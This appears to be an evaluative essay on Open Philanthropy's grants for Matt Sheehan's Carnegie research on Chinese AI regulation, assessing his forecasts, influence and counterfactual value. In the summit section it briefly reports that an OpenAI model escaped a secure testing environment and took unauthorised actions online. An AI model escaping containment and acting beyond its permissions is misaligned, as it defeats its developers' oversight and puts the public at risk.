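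This account gives more weight to real-world conditions than the earlier papers did. The two are compatible if those conditions mainly affect how strict a rule is, while experts and officials work out its content. But the pattern rests on only a few changes of direction. It no longer gives a clear forecast, because a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence in the country's AI while the economy remained weak. The paper names no funder, though its date and subject fit the second grant.

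### Can the party ignore its own rules?

In Sheehan's view, China's AI regulations matter even if Xi and the party can disregard any they like. Sheehan accepts that the rules protect Chinese citizens from companies but do not offer the same protection from the party-state. But the rules also change how companies build AI products, some of which China exports. They could affect how language models in Indonesia handle sensitive content, for example, or which safety features self-driving cars have in Europe.

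The delivery platforms provide some evidence for this. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan in 2022 that changing its algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan reported that its system now made four estimates of the delivery time and chose the longest. Sheehan didn't try to measure whether drivers were better off, and anecdotal evidence suggested that their work was still gruelling and insecure.

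Sheehan's answer is a good reason to study rules for companies. It is less reassuring about catastrophic risk, because the same rules would only weakly constrain a dangerous system that the party itself wanted. Some provisions do little to constrain even companies. Singer and Sheehan, for instance, considered the duty to "actively transmit positive energy" too vague to enforce.

### The turn to frontier AI safety

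China's early AI rules dealt mainly with online content rather than the catastrophic risks that most concerned Open Philanthropy. Sheehan turned to those risks in an August 2024 article, which lists no funder. Its subject fits both grants, but it was published after the first grant ended and before the second began.

Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that concern about extreme risks had spread from leading Chinese scientists to policymakers. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and a government adviser, co-wrote a paper on AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. Gao and his co-authors expected a catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined prominent Western researchers in a similar warning in 2023. China also signed the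 declaration of the UK's AI Safety Summit that year, although Sheehan noted that it may have signed only to keep its place in international talks.

In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. The statement was hard to interpret, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and officials often use it for censorship or cybersecurity. The phrase appeared in a passage on threats to public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and a separate section of the document dealt with AI-generated content. From this placement, Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public, but couldn't tell which ones. An official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the People's Daily called for research on the safety of the most advanced models.

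Sheehan thought a new Chinese institution for AI safety would be a stronger sign of commitment. One, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) gave the first detailed account of it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drawing on dozens of interviews. They found it was a network of existing institutions whose main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it didn't appear to test models itself, and it had no obvious staff or budget of its own. The founders seemed truly worried about catastrophic risks, but the government probably supported them mainly because it wanted a role in international discussions.

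The paper names no funder. It falls within the second grant's dates and broad subject, but Sheehan only commented on drafts, and Carnegie published it under the Technology and International Affairs Program. There is therefore little reason to credit it to the grant.

That programme and the Asia Program share the China AI Initiative, which Sheehan and Singer co-direct. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page, its staff analyse Chinese AI using local sources, fieldwork and data, arrange discussions among American, Chinese and other experts, and help build a wider community of analysts. They also study robotics and US-China competition. Seven of the ten team members belong to the technology programme. The page doesn't list a funder. Even if Open Philanthropy's money supports Sheehan's part, the initiative is much broader than the grant project.

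### China and the proposed AI slowdown

The disagreement over how seriously China takes extreme risks became more urgent in 2026, when the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, a research assistant in the Asia Program, examined the Chinese response in an article published that November, during the second grant's term. The article's subject closely matches the grant's new focus on frontier AI companies.

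In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for slowing AI development but also for tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and some observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety altogether. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagreed. They pointed out that officials had mostly attacked what Amodei said about China and had said little about the slowdown itself. Similar proposals from American companies and their employees in June and July had drawn some press coverage in China but no official response. They found much scepticism among Chinese technology and policy experts about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible, but no outright rejection. Some influential figures told them they were increasingly worried about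 the risks and interested in a slowdown as one possible response.

Other evidence from the same weeks is mixed. In mid-November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Sheehan considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the journal didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view.

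Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that several senior Chinese advisers publicly opposed the American proposals at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. One of them, Gao Wen, said that "development is paramount", although his earlier paper had warned of catastrophe. Gao's position is closer to rejection than to the scepticism that Sheehan and Zhuang described. Chinese experts may speak more freely in private than on a public panel, but other researchers can't easily check what unnamed people said in conversation.

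## What is known of the grants' effect

Open Philanthropy, Carnegie and outside reviewers do not appear to have published any evaluation of the two grants. Open Philanthropy's record of the 2022 grant contains no measure of success, and Good Ventures' record of the 2025 grant mentions the earlier support without assessing it. Staff may have reviewed the work privately before funding more of it. Outsiders can still check whether Sheehan produced the research readers were told to expect and whether it was right, but they would find it much harder to learn whether anyone acted on it.

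### Two papers out of three

In July 2023 Sheehan announced a series of three papers, and The Wire China's *Matt Sheehan on How China Is Shaping Its AI World* (2023) repeated the plan a month later. The second paper would cover the rules on recommendation algorithms, and the third would cover deep synthesis and the debate over generative AI. The second paper, published in February 2024, also covered deep synthesis, and Sheehan promised a "third and final paper" on the generative AI regulation alone.

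That paper does not seem to have appeared. As of December 2026, it is missing from the Carnegie Endowment's page for the China AI Initiative, which features the 2024 paper, and from the list of work on Sheehan's website. Both pages show only selected work, but one of them would probably include the series' final paper if it had been published in the almost three years since the 2024 paper.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) covers some of the same material. It divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods, and the generative AI regulation is one episode in the third. The paper devotes much less space to that regulation than the 2024 paper gave to each of the two it covered. This is a gap for a funder worried about advanced AI because, of these regulations, the generative AI rules apply most directly to advanced models.

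It would be unfair to call this a broken promise to Open Philanthropy, because Sheehan announced the series to readers and the grant record doesn't mention any number of papers. Sheehan may have found better uses for the time. Shorter pieces on the website discuss China's draft rules for AI companions and the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which shows growing official concern about losing control of advanced systems. Loss of control is closer to Open Philanthropy's interests than a history of the 2023 rules would have been. The Carnegie Endowment also published a commentary by Sheehan in June 2026, during the second grant's term.

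### How the predictions turned out

The 2023 paper contains several forecasts specific enough to check.

The most important was a national AI law. In June 2023 China's State Council, roughly its cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a draft that year. Sheehan noted that there were no firm deadlines, but thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and take another six to eighteen months to revise. On the slowest version of that timeline, China would have had a law by about mid-2026.

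China still has no unified national law on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on November 4. The day before, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, had promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. On November 6, the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctica. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among them, but reports that the committee also ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

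The drafts of an AI law that have circulated can make the process look more advanced than it is. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) translates one of them, a scholars' proposal from a law school institute in Shanghai. Official signals have been weaker. Changhao, who writes the NPC Observer newsletter, found no meaningful news of an AI law in the year-end reports of the legislature's committees, according to *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*. In March 2026 the legislature's chairman promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The State Council went further in May and put faster work on a comprehensive law on its agenda, MLex reported in *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). But Xinhua's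 summary of the year's plans, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), named about ten planned laws and regulations without mentioning AI.

Sheehan's timetable was therefore wrong. His broader forecast, that narrow rules would eventually lead to a general law, could still come true, since officials continue to say they want one. The forecast relied heavily on the government's own announcement, so it is a poor test of Sheehan's policy funnel.

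Meanwhile the legislature took a smaller step. It amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, according to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*. Rimjhim Singh reported in *Business Standard* in October 2025 that a proposed amendment to the law would tighten rules on AI safety and ethics.

Sheehan was right that China would keep issuing targeted rules. By early 2024 regulators had turned to regulating facial recognition. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes stricter enforcement this year to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors. Sheehan's prediction was fairly safe, though, because regulators had published at least one new draft in each of the previous three years, and slow progress on a national law gave them more reason to continue.

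The forecast about the CAC was less obvious, and it has held up fairly well. Sheehan thought the CAC might find it harder to keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content, its speciality. The Ministry of Science and Technology seemed the likeliest to gain, but the NDRC, which the 2023 paper didn't discuss, became more prominent. Singer and Sheehan list it beside the CAC as a key agency for the period from late 2022 to early 2025, and say the party gave it the job of aligning innovation policy with national development goals. Sheehan is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, but later events point the same way. NDRC officials spoke publicly about advancing AI legislation in July 2026, as MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026) reported, and again in November. The CAC has still taken many of the steps to control AI-generated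 content, so it seems to be sharing its lead rather than losing it.

The quickest success concerned a draft rule requiring a chatbot's training data and output to be "true and accurate". Sheehan called this a "potentially insurmountable hurdle", because language models learn from huge amounts of text scraped from the web and sometimes invent facts. The final rules, released later the same month, required providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy rather than ensure it. Sheehan added a note to the paper calling the new version "significantly less restrictive". Sheehan's technical judgement was good, but Chinese critics were already making similar objections in a debate Sheehan was following.

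One of the paper's judgements looks weaker now. Sheehan described global leadership in AI governance as a "nice-to-have" for China that had little to do with its early regulations. That may well have been true of the rules on news apps and deepfakes, but China has since ratified the agreement on a new international AI organisation. Anyone who had relied on the 2023 paper to predict China's diplomacy would probably have expected it to do less.

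### Who has used the research

The Wire China interviewed Sheehan about the 2023 paper within weeks of its publication, and the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, another policy institute, published an adapted version of it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, recorded Sheehan's paper for its students. BlueDot gave them a more structured account of Chinese policy than of other governments' policies because it expected them to know less about how China makes decisions. China Media Project later ran a feature on Sheehan and on Chinese officials' growing concern about AI's dangers.

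Journalists and teachers evidently found the work useful. That has some value in itself to Open Philanthropy, which wants more people to be able to work on AI policy. But this doesn't show that an official or a company made a different decision after reading the paper.

There is little evidence that governments have used the research the grants funded. The Carnegie Endowment's page on Matt Sheehan says numerous government agencies have cited his research, but names only one, the US National Security Commission on AI. The commission published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October, before Open Philanthropy made its first grant, so it must have cited earlier work. The page also lists several newspapers that have cited him, but not when or for what.

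It is unclear whether a legislature or ministry has cited the papers from the grant period, or whether Sheehan has testified about them. Private influence would be even harder to detect, because officials rarely say publicly which briefing changed their minds, and Track 2 dialogues depend on discretion. According to Carnegie's staff page, Singer has convened such talks between American and Chinese AI experts, but the page doesn't link them to either grant.

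No American official is publicly known to have said that one of these papers changed a decision. Such a statement would be stronger evidence of the grants' effect than many press citations. Sheehan had similar evidence in his own work on China's food delivery workers, where advisers who had worked on the regulation confirmed what had led to the new protections.

### What would have happened without the money

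Sheehan was already studying Chinese AI rules when the first grant arrived, so Open Philanthropy can't have given Sheehan the idea. In January 2022, two months before the award, Carnegie published a commentary by Sheehan on China's new AI governance initiatives. An earlier project from Sheehan's years at MacroPolo, the Global AI Talent Tracker, maps where top AI researchers train and work.

Sheehan's August 2024 article on Chinese views of AI safety also appeared between the two grant terms. Carnegie may have paid for it with money left over from the first grant, but it is equally possible that the work would have continued without Open Philanthropy's funding.

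One of Carnegie's other AI donors could have paid for the work. Carnegie also had some more flexible money, including part of a three-year, $1,125,000 award that the Packard Foundation made in 2023, some of it for general support. None of this shows that anyone else would have paid for two long studies of Chinese regulations, which took interviews and a great deal of reading in Chinese. Without that funding, a scholar might have written more short commentaries instead.

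The cost of each additional paper depends on how much of the work would have happened without the grants. If a hypothetical donor gives $600,000 and a think tank produces six papers, each appears to cost $100,000. But if four of them would have appeared anyway, the donor has paid for only two additional papers, at $300,000 each. In general, the real cost is the apparent cost divided by the share of the work that depended on the grant, which is one third in this example. Nobody has published an estimate of that share for Sheehan's project.

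The calculation is a little unfair to Open Philanthropy, because it counts the money for the other four papers as wasted. If a grant pays for work that Carnegie would otherwise have funded itself, Carnegie can spend its own money on something else. Open Philanthropy would probably value another study of AI safety in China more than a project unrelated to catastrophic risk.

By 2023, as Sheehan acknowledged, a community of analysts was translating and explaining important Chinese policy documents, often within days of their release. Policymakers would therefore have known roughly what the rules required without Sheehan's work. They would have been less likely to learn where the rules came from, which Sheehan covered in the more original part of the research.

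### What the second grant suggests

Open Philanthropy funded Sheehan again, which is the best public clue to its own opinion of his earlier work. Its staff had three years to see what he produced, and they chose the new proposal from an open call. They would have had little reason to support him on a closely related subject if they had thought the earlier work poor.

A grant funds future work, and Open Philanthropy's staff may have made this one for reasons unrelated to the first grant's results. Interest in Chinese AI had grown sharply after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, a few months before the award. Sheehan was also an obvious person to study it, whatever the first papers had achieved. The staff could judge the quality of the research by reading it, but they would have found it about as hard as anyone else to tell whether it had changed a policy.

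The second grant was $153,985 less than the first, which is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy was disappointed. Carnegie may have asked for less or found other money for part of the project, and neither organisation has published the sum Carnegie requested.

An evaluation of the grants would have to judge any policy they influenced as well as prove the influence, because Open Philanthropy has long had the problem of not knowing whether reaching a policy goal would do good or harm. If Sheehan's work persuaded American officials that China took AI safety seriously, for example, the officials might negotiate useful safeguards, or they might trust promises that China didn't keep.

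### The September 2026 summit

If research on international AI governance is judged by whether governments reach agreements, the meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026 was a failure. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026), written for Carnegie's American Statecraft Program, Jeffrey Prescott criticised both leaders for doing almost nothing about AI safety during a lavish state visit. He thought history might remember the summit as a "fatal blunder" if a serious AI accident followed.

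The inaction was more striking because OpenAI announced that same week that it had paused training its most capable models after one of them escaped a secure testing environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Several heads of AI companies were in Washington, but Trump had invited them to a state dinner with Xi rather than to a negotiation.

The two governments had proposals to consider. Before the summit, Trump's team had announced an AI dialogue and a hotline with China, although the hotline may have been little more than an agreement between the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier to take each other's calls. Carnegie had published ideas for safety measures that each country could take in parallel, and an article on how to build a proper hotline.

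According to Prescott, the obstacle was that the leaders didn't want to act. Two days before the state dinner, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. After meeting Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI where it was and claimed that China agreed. A better paper on how the CAC drafts its regulations probably wouldn't have changed their minds.

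An agreement would have been almost as hard to credit to Sheehan, because presidents have many advisers and many reasons to sign one, including trade, domestic politics and fear after an accident. The research could also be useful without any agreement, for example by helping American officials understand a new Chinese rule or avoid mistaking an attack on one company's chief executive for a rejection of all cooperation.
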